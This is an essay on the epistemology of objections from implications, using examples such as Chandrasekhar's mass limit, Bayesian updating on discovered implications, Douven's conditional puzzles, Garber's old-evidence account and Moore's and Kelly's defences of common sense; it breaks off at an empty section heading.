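# Whether a theory's strange or unwelcome implications should lower confidence in it

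## What it means to object to a theory's implications

An objection from implications is an argument against a theory based on what would follow if the theory were true. The objector rejects the theory because it implies something unbelievable, and need not find a fault in the evidence for it. Mathematicians, physicists, moral philosophers and technology forecasters all argue this way. In mathematics, the argument can amount to a proof. In other fields, people disagree about its strength, since it has been used against true theories as well as false ones.

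A clear example comes from astrophysics. In 1930 Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, a young physicist sailing from India to England, was thinking about white dwarfs, the small, dense remnants of burnt-out stars. The pressure of electrons crowded together inside a white dwarf holds it up against its own gravity. Chandrasekhar had already applied the quantum statistics of electrons to earlier work on these stars by Ralph Fowler of Cambridge. On the voyage he added special relativity and found that a star of more than 0.91 times the Sun's mass could not become a white dwarf. The accepted view was that every star ends as one. According to *The Chandrasekhar-Eddington dispute*, on the University of St Andrews' MacTutor history of mathematics site, Fowler and the astrophysicist Arthur Milne were sceptical of this limit because they could not say what would happen to a heavier star. Such a star would apparently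 keep contracting with nothing to stop it, and Arthur Eddington later said that a law of nature ought to forbid this.

Quantum statistics and special relativity were both accepted physics, and no direct observation supported or contradicted the limit. Fowler could have concluded that heavy stars do something extraordinary when they die, or that the calculation contained a mistake. He could also have become somewhat less sure of several things at once, which is usually closer to correct.

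### The terms of the argument

A theory here is any set of claims about how some part of the world works, such as the claim that planets move in ellipses. A strict implication of a theory is a claim that must be true if the theory is true. If all planets move in ellipses, for example, then Mars does. A probable implication is a claim that the theory makes likely. If a coin is fair, a thousand tosses will very probably give between 400 and 600 heads, though 700 is possible.

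Chandrasekhar's calculation had implications of both kinds. The mass limit followed strictly from the physics and a model of the star's structure, but endless contraction did not, because a heavy star might shed matter first. In 1935 Chandrasekhar proposed that stars above the limit lose mass until they fall below it, in which case every star would become a white dwarf.

Credence is how confident someone is that a claim is true, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. An astronomer with a credence of 0.9 that all stars end as white dwarfs is confident but not certain.

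Two valid patterns of inference connect theories to their implications. Both can start from the same conditional, such as "if this animal is a whale, it is a mammal." In modus ponens, we add that the animal is a whale and conclude that it is a mammal. In modus tollens, we add that it is not a mammal and conclude that it is not a whale. Logic alone does not determine which pattern to use. If a theory in physics implies a strange fate for heavy stars, someone who trusts the physics can conclude that heavy stars have that fate, while someone who is sure that no star does can conclude that the physics contains an error.

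Modus tollens is also inconclusive when a theory makes an implication only probable. A ticket in a fair lottery will probably lose, but a winning ticket does not prove that somebody rigged the draw. When a probable implication turns out to be false, credence in the theory can fall a great deal or hardly at all.

Reductio ad absurdum means arguing against a claim by deriving something contradictory or unacceptable from it. Nicholas Rescher's *Reductio ad Absurdum*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates it with division by zero. If x is a number other than zero and x ÷ 0 is some definite number Q, then x = 0 × Q, so x = 0. This contradicts the assumption that x is not zero, so no such Q exists.

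In Rescher's general pattern, the contradiction comes from the assumption under attack together with facts that the arguer takes as established, and this matters well outside mathematics. Suppose A leads to B, B to C, and C to D, and D is false. A is then untenable only for someone who accepts all three links and the denial of D. Anyone more confident in A than in the link from B to C can reject that link instead.

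### Four complaints that sound alike

"That's absurd" can express several complaints. Rescher sorts the consequences used in a reductio into self-contradictions, falsehoods, and implausibilities or anomalies. ICAR's *Absurd*, an entry in a dictionary of argumentation, lists reduction to the impossible, the false, the ridiculous and the undesirable. Rescher puts *ad incommodum* with the implausible, while the dictionary translates it as "to the undesirable", so even the technical vocabulary blurs the difference between implications that are hard to believe and those that are hard to live with.

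For the purpose of asking what an implication does to a theory, four complaints need separating:

1. The implication contradicts itself, or contradicts an observation.
2. It is improbable on grounds that have nothing to do with the theory.
3. It is unfamiliar, or hard to imagine.
4. It would be bad if it were true.

A contradiction can refute a theory outright. The classic example is the Greek proof that the side and diagonal of a square have no common unit of length. Suppose some unit fits exactly m times into the side and n times into the diagonal, where m and n are whole numbers with no common divisor greater than 1. Pythagoras's theorem gives n² = 2m². So n² is even, which makes n even, and we can write n = 2k. Then 4k² = 2m², so m² = 2k², and m is even as well. But then m and n share the divisor 2, which contradicts the supposition, so no such unit exists. Rescher adds that Hippasus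 of Metapontum disclosed this result to the chagrin of the other followers of Pythagoras, though their chagrin had no bearing on the proof.

Observation can also refute a theory, though a little less conclusively, because the observation may be mistaken and so may the step from theory to implication. UT Austin's *Reductio ad Absurdum*, part of a logic text for students, includes the argument that the earth can't be flat, because people would be falling off the edges if it were, and they aren't. The conclusion and the observation are both true, but the step from a flat earth to people falling off is weak, because a believer in a flat earth can reply that nobody lives near an edge.

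An implication can be improbable without having been shown to be false. Suppose an engineer's new formula implies that a footbridge will carry ten times the load of any similar bridge on record. The record is a reason to doubt that implication, even for someone who has never heard of the formula. It is an example of independent support, meaning evidence for a theory, or against its implication, that does not rest on how strange the implication seems. The record therefore counts against the formula too. How much it counts depends on how good it is, how much other support the formula has, and how closely the prediction is tied to the formula.

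From here on, a strange implication means one that *seems* improbable given what one believes apart from the theory. The word "seems" makes the definition cover the third complaint too, since things often seem improbable because they are new, as well as because of a record like the engineer's. In 1930, Fowler and Milne did not know what would happen to a star above the limit. Taken alone, this showed only what they and their field had yet to learn. It would count against the limit only if they could have expected to know the answer, supposing there was one.

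An unwelcome implication is one that a person would prefer to be false, whether or not it seems improbable. Frans van Eemeren and Garssen (2019), in *And then you are left holding the baby!*, invent a speaker who holds that the sun will never stop functioning, because otherwise life on earth would become impossible. Life would indeed become impossible, but that is no evidence that the sun will keep functioning. Bad consequences count when the conclusion is about what to do. The Austin text argues for hiring more food inspectors because contaminated food will otherwise reach the supermarkets, and the badness of that outcome is the right sort of reason for hiring them. Van Eemeren and Garssen likewise hold that the value of an outcome can support an action but not a description.

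In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume distinguished between absurd and dangerous implications while defending the view that human actions have causes as regular as those of matter. Opponents called the view dangerous to religion and morality. Hume answered that an opinion which leads to absurdities is certainly false, "but 'tis not certain an opinion is false, because 'tis of dangerous consequence." He went on to argue that his view was good for religion and morality. His claim about absurdities holds if the word means contradictions, but "certainly" is much too strong if it also covers whatever strikes a reader as outlandish.

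### Two named fallacies

Textbooks have names for the bad versions of the last two complaints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives a working definition of a fallacy as an argument that seems better than it is.

In an argument from incredulity, someone concludes that a claim is false because they cannot imagine how it could be true. Richard Dawkins calls this the Argument from Personal Incredulity in *Good Design*, a chapter of *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). He was criticizing a book by Hugh Montefiore, then Bishop of Birmingham, who doubted that natural selection could explain the course of evolution. In one chapter of that book, Dawkins counted 35 remarks to the effect that something was impossible or hard to believe. In one of them, Montefiore questioned why polar bears would have evolved white camouflage when they have no predators in the Arctic. The bears need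 it to creep up on seals. Dawkins objected that Montefiore had treated the limits of his own knowledge of the Arctic as a difficulty for Darwin.

Yet in the same chapter Dawkins treats another of the bishop's arguments, taken from C. E. Raven, with more respect. Raven argued that the cuckoo's habits, such as the mother laying in other birds' nests and the chick throwing out its rivals, are each useless without the rest, and that the odds against all of them arising together by chance are astronomical. Dawkins calls this sort of reasoning "more respectable" because measuring how improbable something is is the right way to judge whether to believe it. He rejects Raven's conclusion because he thinks Raven measured the improbability wrongly, since natural selection is not chance and a rudimentary version of a complex adaptation is better than none. So Dawkins, who did more than most to make incredulity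 sound like a mistake, accepts improbability as a reason for doubt if it has been measured correctly.

An appeal to consequences concludes that a claim is false because something bad would follow if it were true. Van Eemeren and Garssen compare it with a valid reductio to show how similar the two are. Someone argues that the theory of evolution cannot be right because it makes us descendants of apes. If they add "and genetic research shows that we are not", the reasoning is valid, though the premise is untrue. The reasoning is worthless if they add "and that would be a horrible idea" instead. If they add "and that is absurd", a listener cannot tell which of the two they meant.

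People seem to recognise such arguments as fallacious when they are stated openly, but to judge them more leniently when the wording blurs fact and preference. Van Eemeren and Garssen asked 31 adults to rate short discussions from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). Open appeals to consequences averaged 2.10. Appeals whose opening claim could be read as a recommendation ("cannot be seen as" in place of "is not") averaged 3.13, while sound arguments scored above 5. The sample is small, and the experiment did not test wording that uses "absurd".

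The Fallacy Files, a reference site on bad arguments, counts an appeal to consequences as a fallacy only when the consequences are irrelevant to whether the claim is true. That condition is right, and it means that calling an argument an "appeal to consequences" does not show that the consequences are irrelevant. In ethics especially, philosophers still dispute whether an unacceptable consequence is evidence against a principle.

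### A question of degree

Calling an appeal to incredulity a "fallacy" does little to settle whether it is a good argument. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies*, examined three textbook fallacies (the argument from ignorance, the circular argument and the slippery slope) and found that each has the same structure as arguments that nearly everyone accepts. The stock examples fail because of their content. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, give two arguments from an absence of evidence. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is weak, but "This drug is safe, because no-one has found any side effects" may be quite good.

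The strength of the drug argument depends on the tests behind it. Let h be one's credence, before any test, that the drug is toxic. Let n be the probability that a test shows a toxic effect if the drug is toxic, and l the probability that it shows none if the drug is harmless. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising credences on new evidence, then gives the credence that the drug is harmless after a test with no toxic effect:

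l(1 − h) / [l(1 − h) + (1 − n)h]

If the prior credence that a drug is harmless is 0.5 (h) and a harmless drug has a 0.95 chance of a clean result (l), the effect of a clean result depends on how often the test catches toxic drugs (n). If it catches nine in ten (n = 0.9), a clean result raises credence in harmlessness from 0.5 to about 0.90. If it catches one in ten (n = 0.1), credence rises only to about 0.51. The results differ because the tests have different likelihood ratios. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, and here it is 9.5 for the good test and about 1.06 for the poor one.

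Hahn and her colleagues' analysis also applies, with little change, to incredulity, which they did not study. Someone who says "I cannot see how this could be true" has tried to think of a way and failed, which amounts to a negative test result. The failure is informative if the person would very likely have found a way had there been one, and nearly worthless otherwise. The bishop, who had no experience of polar bears, would have found a way only one time in ten when there was one. A specialist who has spent years looking for a mechanism would be more likely to find it, though it would be hard to say how much more likely.

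People seem to have some sense of this. Hahn and colleagues had 73 students and staff at Cardiff University read short dialogues and rate, from 0 to 10, how convinced the listener should now be. Arguments from reliable sources averaged 5.58 and arguments from unreliable ones 3.21. A second experiment tested arguments with the same form as the ghost argument, that something is true because nobody has denied it. These averaged 3.36 across four topics, which is weak but not worthless, and 6.16 when the source was a library catalogue, where a reader would expect a missing book to be marked. The experiments show how people judge arguments, but the case for judging them that way rests on probability theory.

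*A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) measures an argument's strength by how much it rationally changes one's beliefs. On this view, the question about a strange implication is how far it should lower confidence, and in which beliefs, rather than whether it refutes the theory.

Someone who doubted Chandrasekhar's conclusion about heavy stars could have doubted quantum statistics, special relativity, the combination of the two, the model of the star, the arithmetic, or the assumption that the star keeps its mass. They could also have doubted the belief that all stars end as white dwarfs. Some of these deserved more doubt than others. Chandrasekhar's limit of 0.91 solar masses relied on an estimate of the composition of stellar matter that later proved wrong, but correcting it only raised the limit to 1.44. Edmund Stoner at Leeds, working separately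 and with a cruder model, had also found a limit, of 1.7 solar masses. A mistake in Chandrasekhar's algebra was therefore a poor explanation for the existence of a limit. Anyone who still found the fate of heavy stars incredible had to doubt either something that both calculations shared or the established picture of how stars end.

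## How an improbable implication limits confidence in a theory

Whatever Fowler and Milne chose to doubt, they could not consistently be more confident in Chandrasekhar's physics and his model of the star, taken together, than in the mass limit that followed from them. The same holds for any theory T and any implication I. Write P(T) for someone's credence in T. If T strictly implies I, then every way for T to be true is also a way for I to be true, and I may be true in other ways besides. So

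P(I) = P(T) + P(I and not T)

and, because no probability is negative,

P(T) ≤ P(I).

Someone with a credence of 0.1 in the implication can therefore have a credence of at most 0.1 in the theory.

For a probable implication the limit is looser. Write P(I | T) for the credence someone gives I on the supposition that T is true. Their credence that T and I are both true is P(T) × P(I | T), which cannot be more than P(I). Dividing gives

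P(T) ≤ P(I) / P(I | T).

If a theory T would make an implication I 0.8 likely, a credence of 0.1 in I limits credence in T to 0.125. If T would make I only 0.5 likely, the limit rises to 0.2. If T makes I no more likely than it already was, the limit is 1 or more, so it rules nothing out. Long arguments often connect a theory to its implication only weakly. If an argument has four steps, each 0.8 likely given the starting point and the earlier steps, its conclusion may be only about 0.41 likely given the starting point. A credence of 0.1 in the conclusion then allows a credence of up to about 0.24 in the starting point.

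The same inequality also sets a minimum credence for the implication. Someone who gives T a credence of 0.9 and thinks T makes I 0.8 likely must give I at least 0.72, however odd I seems. The inequality rules out certain combinations of credences but doesn't determine which credence should change, and philosophers dispute how to decide that.

### Discovering an implication

People usually form an opinion of a theory before they know all its implications. The engineer's formula from the previous section, for example, implies that a footbridge will carry ten times the load of any similar bridge on record. Suppose an inspector has a credence of 0.6 in the formula (T) and 0.1 in the bridge carrying that load (I), and has not yet noticed that T implies I. She treats them as independent, meaning that she would give I 0.1 whether or not the formula were right, so she gets her credence in each combination,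 such as "T and not I", by multiplying her credences in its two parts. When she works out that T implies I, she has to reduce her credence in "T and not I" to zero and scale up the other three so that they add up to 1.

| Case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Formula right, bridge carries the load | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Formula right, bridge does not | 0.54 | 0 |
| Formula wrong, bridge carries the load | 0.04 | 0.09 |
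| Formula wrong, bridge does not | 0.36 | 0.78 |

Her credence in the formula falls from 0.6 to 0.13, and her credence in the bridge carrying the load rises from 0.1 to 0.22.

These changes go in the same direction whatever the numbers are. In *Learning From Conditionals*, Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019) prove that if a person is unsure whether I would hold if T did, then learns that "T and not I" is false and updates by Bayes' theorem, they always become less confident in T and more confident in I. The discovery rules out some of the ways T could have been true but none of the ways it could have been false.

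Eva and colleagues credit the observation to Popper and Miller (1983), who used it in *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability* to argue that evidence never supports a hypothesis beyond what follows from it by deduction. One step in their argument is that learning T lowers the probability of "if T then I", read as "not both T and not I", by (1 − P(T)) × (1 − P(I | T)). The inspector gave that conditional 0.46 at the start. If she learned that the formula was right, she would have to lower it by 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, to 0.10. If learning one claim lowers the probability of another, learning the second also lowers the probability of the first, so learning the conditional lowers the probability of T. As Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* recounts, most philosophers reject the conclusion about induction because they do not accept that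 the conditional captures the part of a hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence; this objection does not affect the arithmetic.

Suppose instead that the formula has correctly predicted the breaking loads of hundreds of earlier bridges, none of them like this one, and the inspector gives it a credence of 0.99 while still giving I 0.1. Her credence in "T and not I" is now 0.891, and her credences in the other combinations add up to 0.109. After she drops "T and not I", her credence in the formula is 0.099/0.109, or 0.91, and her credence in the bridge carrying the load is 0.92. She now believes something she had thought very unlikely, and has lost only a little confidence in the formula.

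The discovery is equally strong evidence against the formula in both cases. "Not both T and not I" was certain to be true if the formula was wrong and had a probability of 0.1 if it was right, so the likelihood ratio is 0.1 and the odds on the formula shrink tenfold. In the first case they go from 3:2 to 3:20, and in the second from 99:1 to 9.9:1. A few more combinations, again treating T and I as independent beforehand, show how the outcome varies:

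| P(T) before | P(I) before | P(T) after | P(I) after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.9999 | 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

T and "not I" conflict, and the better supported belief loses less credence. Let m be the credence in "T and not I" before the discovery that T implies I. Ruling out that combination lowers credence in T by m(1 − P(T))/(1 − m), and credence in "not I" by m × P(I)/(1 − m). The ratio of the two falls is therefore 1 − P(T) to P(I), the ratio of the person's initial doubts about the two beliefs. The first time, the inspector doubted the formula four times as much as she doubted that the bridge would fail to carry the load (0.4 against 0.1), so her credence in the formula fell four times as much. With the well-tested formula, the doubts were 0.01 and 0.1, so her credence in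 the formula fell a tenth as much as her credence that the bridge would fail. Even a credence of 0.99 in a theory therefore does not protect it against an implication with a credence of 0.001, as the fourth row shows.

The ratio holds even if T and I are not independent, but the size of the changes depends on whether they are. Suppose the inspector had already suspected that the bridge could be that strong only if the formula was right, so that her whole 0.1 for I came from cases where T was true. "T and not I" would then have started at 0.5 instead of 0.54, and dropping it would have left both T and I at 0.2. With starting credences of 0.6 in T and 0.1 in I, dropping "T and not I" can never leave T above 0.2.

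### Counting the same implication twice

Once the inspector has made this revision, P(I | T) is 1. If a colleague reminds her that the formula would make the bridge absurdly strong, her odds on the formula stay the same, because her 0.13 already reflects that implication. Likewise, if a theory's strange implication was obvious from the start, someone who understood it when giving the theory a probability of 0.3 has no reason to lower that probability because of the implication. Garber (1983) makes the matching point about favourable evidence in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*: if someone builds a hypothesis to fit a known fact, the fit is already part of its initial probability and cannot raise it later.

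Strößner and Hahn (2023), in *How Well Do Humans Learn Conditional Probabilities?*, call learning what one already believed "vacuous learning" and tested whether people recognise it. In one of their stories, Maria has gone on either a bike tour or a boat trip, and her friend Pierre wonders whether she will be back for dinner. He then learns something about bike tours, which in some versions he already believed. Participants rated how this should change his expectation about dinner, from −2 (much less likely) to 2 (much more likely). When the information was old, the mean ratings were 0.20 and 0.07, neither clearly different from zero. When it was new, they were 0.54 for good news and −0.39 for bad. But these results cover only the 57 of 117 participants who met the inclusion criteria; most of the others failed reading checks. With everyone included, the mean rating for new bad news was −0.02.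 The experiment also measured belief in the consequent (dinner), so it doesn't show how well people avoid lowering their confidence in a theory twice for the same implication.

A subtler mistake concerns the low credence in the implication. Any credence in I is an average over the case where T is true and the case where it is false:

P(I) = P(T) × P(I | T) + P(not T) × P(I | not T).

The inspector's 0.1 applied to both cases. Suppose instead that the formula is about a new alloy, and that she got her 0.1 from the record of steel bridges without considering the alloy. Her 0.1 is then P(I | not T), the chance that the bridge carries the load if the formula is wrong, and she has no opinion about what happens if it is right. When she works out that T implies I, she sets P(I | T) to 1, and her credence in I becomes 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64. Her credence in the formula stays at 0.6.

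The same two starting numbers can therefore leave the formula with a probability of 0.13 or 0.6, depending on whether her grounds for doubting I would still be grounds for doubting it if T were true. If engineers had already loaded bridges of the same alloy and design until they collapsed, their results would count against I even if the formula were right, and so would count against the formula. The record of steel bridges is at most weak evidence of this kind. Independent evidence against an implication has to pass this test before it can be used against the theory. Fowler's earlier work on white dwarfs left out special relativity and put no upper limit on their mass. Insofar as the belief that every star can become a white dwarf rested on that work, it was poor evidence about what happens when relativity is included.

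### The ski trip and the garden party

Some philosophers think that the rule of dropping "T and not I" gives wrong answers even in simple cases. The best-known counterexample comes from Igor Douven and Richard Dietz. Harry is surprised to see his friend Sue buying a ski outfit. He knows she recently took an exam and thinks she probably failed. Then another friend tells him that if Sue passed, her father will take her skiing. Harry now finds it *more* likely that she passed, although under the rule, learning "if A then C" lowers credence in A.

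Eva and colleagues reply that Harry has learned both the conditional and that Sue bought the outfit, and that learning of the purchase accounts for the rise. *Probabilities of conditionals and previsions of iterated conditionals* (2019) also attributes the rise to the added information, although it takes the probability of a conditional to be P(C | A), so that learning the conditional alone does not change the probability of A.

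The reply gets the overall change right but attributes the rise to the wrong step. *How to Revise Beliefs from Conditionals* (Hartmann and Hahn 2021) gives numbers for the example. Harry starts with a credence of 0.3 that Sue passed. He gives a ski trip a probability of 0.4 if she passed and 0.1 if she failed, and buying an outfit a probability of 0.8 if there is a trip and 0.2 if there isn't. Seeing the outfit raises his credence that she passed from 0.3 to 0.42. Tom's remark, treated as ruling out "passed and no trip", then lowers it to about 0.35, whereas in the story the remark raises it.

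A better account is that Harry had seen no connection between exams and skiing, and that Tom supplied one. Before Tom speaks, Harry gives the trip a probability of 0.1 whether or not Sue passed, so the outfit is no evidence about the exam and his credence that she passed stays at 0.3. Tom's remark raises the probability of a trip given that she passed to 1, but is not in itself evidence about whether she did. It does make the outfit evidence that she passed, and Harry's credence rises to 0.57. *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals* (2021) treats the example similarly. In its model, the listener comes to believe that the two things are connected, and her other observations then change her belief in the antecedent.

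The same model covers one of Douven's examples, in which learning a conditional lowers confidence in its antecedent. Betty hears that if Kevin passed his driving test, his parents will throw a garden party. She has just seen them digging up their garden, so a party is unlikely, and she concludes that Kevin probably failed. Her reasoning is a sound objection from an improbable implication, because the state of the garden is evidence against a party whether or not Kevin passed.

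In a third example, from Douven and Jan-Willem Romeijn, Sarah learns that if it rains tomorrow, she and her sister cannot have drinks at their hotel, because a wedding party has taken the indoor area. Her credence in rain should not change. Eva and colleagues agree, and reply that she has learned of an obstacle unrelated to the weather. When they include it in the calculation, the probability of rain stays the same. Sarah's earlier confidence about the drinks assumed that the indoor area would be free, so once she knew about the wedding, that confidence was no evidence against rain.

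### When the link is only probable

When T makes I only likely, "T and not I" remains possible. Eva and Hartmann (2018), in *Bayesian Argumentation and the Value of Logical Validity*, show that adapting the rule to this case by adjusting the credence in "not both T and not I" gives the wrong result. Suppose there is gold in exactly one of four regions, north-west, south-west, north-east or south-east, each with a probability of 1/4. Someone announces that if the gold is in the west, there is a probability of 1/2 that it is in the south-west. This adds no information, because the two western regions were already equally likely. But the adapted rule would lower the probability of "not both in the west and outside the south-west" from 3/4 to 1/2, which doubles the probability of the north-west and raises that of the west as a whole from 1/2 to 2/3.

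The usual alternative is to change one's credences as little as possible while giving P(I | T) its required value. This needs a measure of how far apart two sets of credences are, and different measures give different answers. Suppose the inspector, again starting from 0.6 and 0.1, learns that the formula makes it 0.8 likely that the bridge will carry the load. Minimising a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, lowers her credence in the formula. If the old and new credences swap places in that measure, her credence in the formula stays at 0.6. Eva and colleagues favour this version, arguing that it serves accuracy best. Hartmann and Hahn reject the standard rule because, in the ski-trip case, strengthening the link first raises and then lowers the credence that Sue passed. They propose raising the credence in "T and I", which always raises the credence in T.

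| Rule | Formula | Bridge carries the load |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change, standard direction | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Smallest change, reversed direction | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Raise "T and I" together | 0.87 | 0.71 |

All three results satisfy the limit P(T) ≤ P(I)/P(I | T), but they give very different probabilities for the formula. Hartmann and Hahn's rule has some appeal for conversation, where a speaker who says "if A then C" often considers A a real possibility. But it looks wrong for a calculation, because finding that a formula probably leads to something incredible is no reason to raise confidence in the formula from 0.6 to 0.87.

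Keeping the credence in T fixed can also be wrong. Strößner and Hahn, whose own model does this, give the example of learning that if Alan committed fraud, he probably did it with Cathy. Someone firmly convinced of Cathy's innocence may reasonably become less sure of Alan's guilt. Eva and colleagues try to allow for such cases by lowering the credence in T if the prior credence in I was below one half, and raising it if the prior credence in I was above one half. This works for the fraud example but can fail in others. Suppose someone thinks it unlikely that the ferry will stop running tomorrow, and then learns that it will probably stop if there is a storm. Under this rule, they should lower their credence in a storm, when in fact they should only raise their credence that the ferry will stop.

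A person should revise their credences differently in the storm and fraud cases, even when the starting credences and the strength of the link are the same in both. A rule that uses only those numbers therefore can't get both cases right. A correct rule must also take into account why the person doubted the implication, the same factor that distinguished the alloy bridge from the steel ones.

### Reasoners who already know every implication

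Everything so far assumes that someone can discover an implication of a theory. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for such discoveries. A logical truth holds in every possible case, so a consistent reasoner must give it a credence of 1, and anyone who gave it less would be willing to take a bet they were bound to lose. An ideal reasoner would know every implication of the formula from the start and would never have given "T and not I" a credence of 0.54.

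Clark Glymour used a related difficulty to object to the whole Bayesian approach. In 1915 Einstein argued for his theory of gravity by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. Under Bayes' theorem, a fact that already has a credence of 1 cannot raise the credence of anything, yet the anomaly plainly supported Einstein's theory. Garber answers that Einstein gained confidence from discovering that the theory *entailed* the anomaly, and that the puzzle arises only because the standard approach assumes he knew this all along.

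Garber objects that simply requiring people to make their credences consistent again when they discover an implication gives too little guidance. P(I | T) can become 1 if credence in T falls, if credence in "T and I" rises, or if both rise. He instead treats "T implies I" as a claim in its own right (L), which can have any credence between 0 and 1 and which people learn like any other claim. He requires only that anyone certain of both T and L be certain of I, and proves that credences can meet this condition without anyone knowing every implication. In his numerical example, I is a known fact, T and L each have a credence of 0.4, and learning L raises the credence in T to 0.75.

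Garber's approach also gives a more general account of the inspector's problem. Learning L multiplies her odds on the formula by the likelihood ratio P(L | T)/P(L | not T). If T and L are both true then so is I, so P(L | T) cannot be more than P(I | T), which for her was 0.1. If she would have given L a probability of 0.5 had the formula been wrong, her odds on the formula shrink at least fivefold, and her credence in it falls from 0.6 to 0.23 or lower. If L was equally likely in each of the three cases that remain possible after she learns it, her credence in the formula falls to 0.13, as in the first table. But if she thought L improbable, say 0.05, whether or not the formula was right, her credence in the formula stays at 0.6 and her credence in I has to rise to at least 0.6.

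The last possibility disappears as the implication I becomes extremely improbable. Garber notes that as credence in I approaches zero, so does credence in the theory T given L, the claim that T implies I, as long as L keeps some appreciable probability. Credence in L given T also approaches zero. Someone who is very sure that the theory is true and the implication is false should therefore suspect the derivation.

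Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that solutions like Garber's fail and that the classical theory can handle old evidence without them. Others have extended Garber's approach to theories that only make the old evidence probable, but *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* objects that these extensions are unsound or poorly motivated. Bayesian Spectacles' *the problem of old evidence* offers a simpler explanation, which is that researchers misjudged how well the theory predicted the evidence and correct the mistake when they think harder.

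The inspector can follow the same advice, so that she counts the record of similar bridges only once. She sets aside her 0.1 and asks what credence the formula deserved before anyone looked at the record, say 0.6. Then, knowing what the formula implies, she asks how much more or less probable the record is if the formula is right than if it is wrong. If the record is a tenth as probable, the odds fall from 3:2 to 3:20, and she arrives at 0.13 again. If it is about as probable either way, as it might be if the earlier bridges were steel and this one uses a new alloy, she stays at 0.6.

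## Whether to give up the theory or accept the implication

When someone believes a theory but also believes that one of its implications is false, they should lose more confidence in the belief with weaker support. The rules of probability don't determine how strong the support for each belief is, and philosophers disagree about this most sharply when an argument supports one belief and the other simply seems obvious.

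In *One Man's Modus Ponens*, the essayist Gwern quotes two arguments of the same form by the mathematician Timothy Gowers. In the first, if a fraction solved x² = 2, some whole number would be both even and odd, so mathematicians conclude that no fraction does. In the second, if some number solves x² = −1, it is neither positive, negative nor zero. Mathematicians accept this implication and call the number *i*. They treat the cases differently because a number that is both even and odd contradicts the arithmetic of whole numbers, while *i* contradicts only the assumption that every number is positive, negative or zero, which they can drop without running into a contradiction. Philosophers seldom have such a clear reason to reject one strange implication and accept another.

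### Moore's hands

A sceptic about the external world argues that people can't know they have hands unless they can rule out being a brain in a vat that receives false experiences, and that nobody can rule this out. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore, in *Proof of an External World* (1939), held up his hands, said "Here is one hand" and "here is another", and concluded that external objects exist. He called this a rigorous proof because the premise differed from the conclusion, he knew the premise to be true, and the conclusion followed. He pointed out that people settle ordinary questions in the same way, for example by pointing to each of three misprints to prove that a page has three.

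Moore admitted that he could not prove the premise, since he would first have to prove that he wasn't dreaming. He held that people know many things they cannot prove. A sceptic probably won't accept that, but Moore gave a better argument in another essay, *Four Forms of Scepticism*. Bertrand Russell had argued that nobody knows for certain that the thing in front of them is a pencil. Moore counted four assumptions in Russell's argument: that he does not know this immediately, that it does not follow logically from anything he does know immediately, that his belief must therefore rest on an inductive or analogical argument, and that nothing resting on such an argument is certain knowledge. Moore disputed only the last, but he was more certain that he knew it was a pencil than of any one of the assumptions, "let alone all four".

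The number of assumptions matters. If several claims cannot all be true, at least one is false, so the probabilities that each is false must add up to at least 1. Russell's four assumptions conflict with the claim that Moore knows he is looking at a pencil. If Moore gives that claim a credence of 0.99, his doubts about the four assumptions must add up to at least 0.99, or about 0.25 each on average. Someone who gives each assumption a credence of 0.95 has total doubts of 0.2, and so can give Moore's claim a credence of at most 0.2. Both people are consistent, and Moore asked how to decide whether it is more rational to be certain of the assumptions or of his claim, but he left the question open.

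### Common sense as evidence

Thomas Kelly (2008), in *Common Sense as Evidence*, answers on Moore's behalf. He mainly targets the theory that particles never make up an inanimate object, which implies that there are no tables, mountains or islands. Kelly thinks we can reject this theory because there are tables. A person judging a theory should use all their evidence, which includes what they know. A detective who ignored every fact he could conceivably doubt might well arrest the wrong suspect.

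This argument protects only what people actually know, and Kelly grants that a prejudice can feel like knowledge to the person who has it. Gwern warns that Moore's reply can be used to justify fanaticism, since a believer in any doctrine can claim to know that the evidence against it is misleading. Kelly thinks that people can usually tell when they know something. That is plausible for claims about tables, but it helps much less with implications about the far future or the inside of a star, where feelings of certainty have no record of being right.

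An opponent might agree that tables exist but object that it is dogmatic to use that fact against a theory that implies otherwise. Kelly answers with two examples. In the first, he has tossed a coin often enough to know it is fair. He then gets a long run of heads and dismisses it on the grounds that any evidence that a fair coin is biased must be misleading. That would be unreasonable, because after the run of heads he no longer knows the coin is fair. In the second, letters keep arriving at his house for a Frederick Jacobs, whom nobody in his family has met. The letters are evidence that Jacobs lives there, but Kelly can dismiss them because he still knows who lives in his house. Kelly thinks we can likewise dismiss an argument that tables don't exist, because we still know that they do.

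Kelly also replies to an opponent who would count the conflict with common sense as a single, tolerable drawback. A theory that denies that twenty-dollar bills exist does not become less credible by denying ten-dollar bills as well. But the theory that there are no tables also contradicts beliefs about geography, furniture and money, which people formed in many different ways, so Kelly counts this conflict as a large and varied body of evidence against the theory.

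Science has often overturned common sense, and Kelly explains how it can when philosophy usually can't. Suppose a theory has a credence of only 0.001 and predicts an observation that would have a probability of 0.0001 if the theory were false. If scientists make that observation, the theory's odds rise by a factor of 10,000 and its credence rises to about 0.91. Anyone can check the observation without first believing the theory. The theory that there are no chairs makes no such prediction, and Kelly notes that nobody expects to confirm it by finding that the chairs are missing.

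### Philosophical assumptions in science

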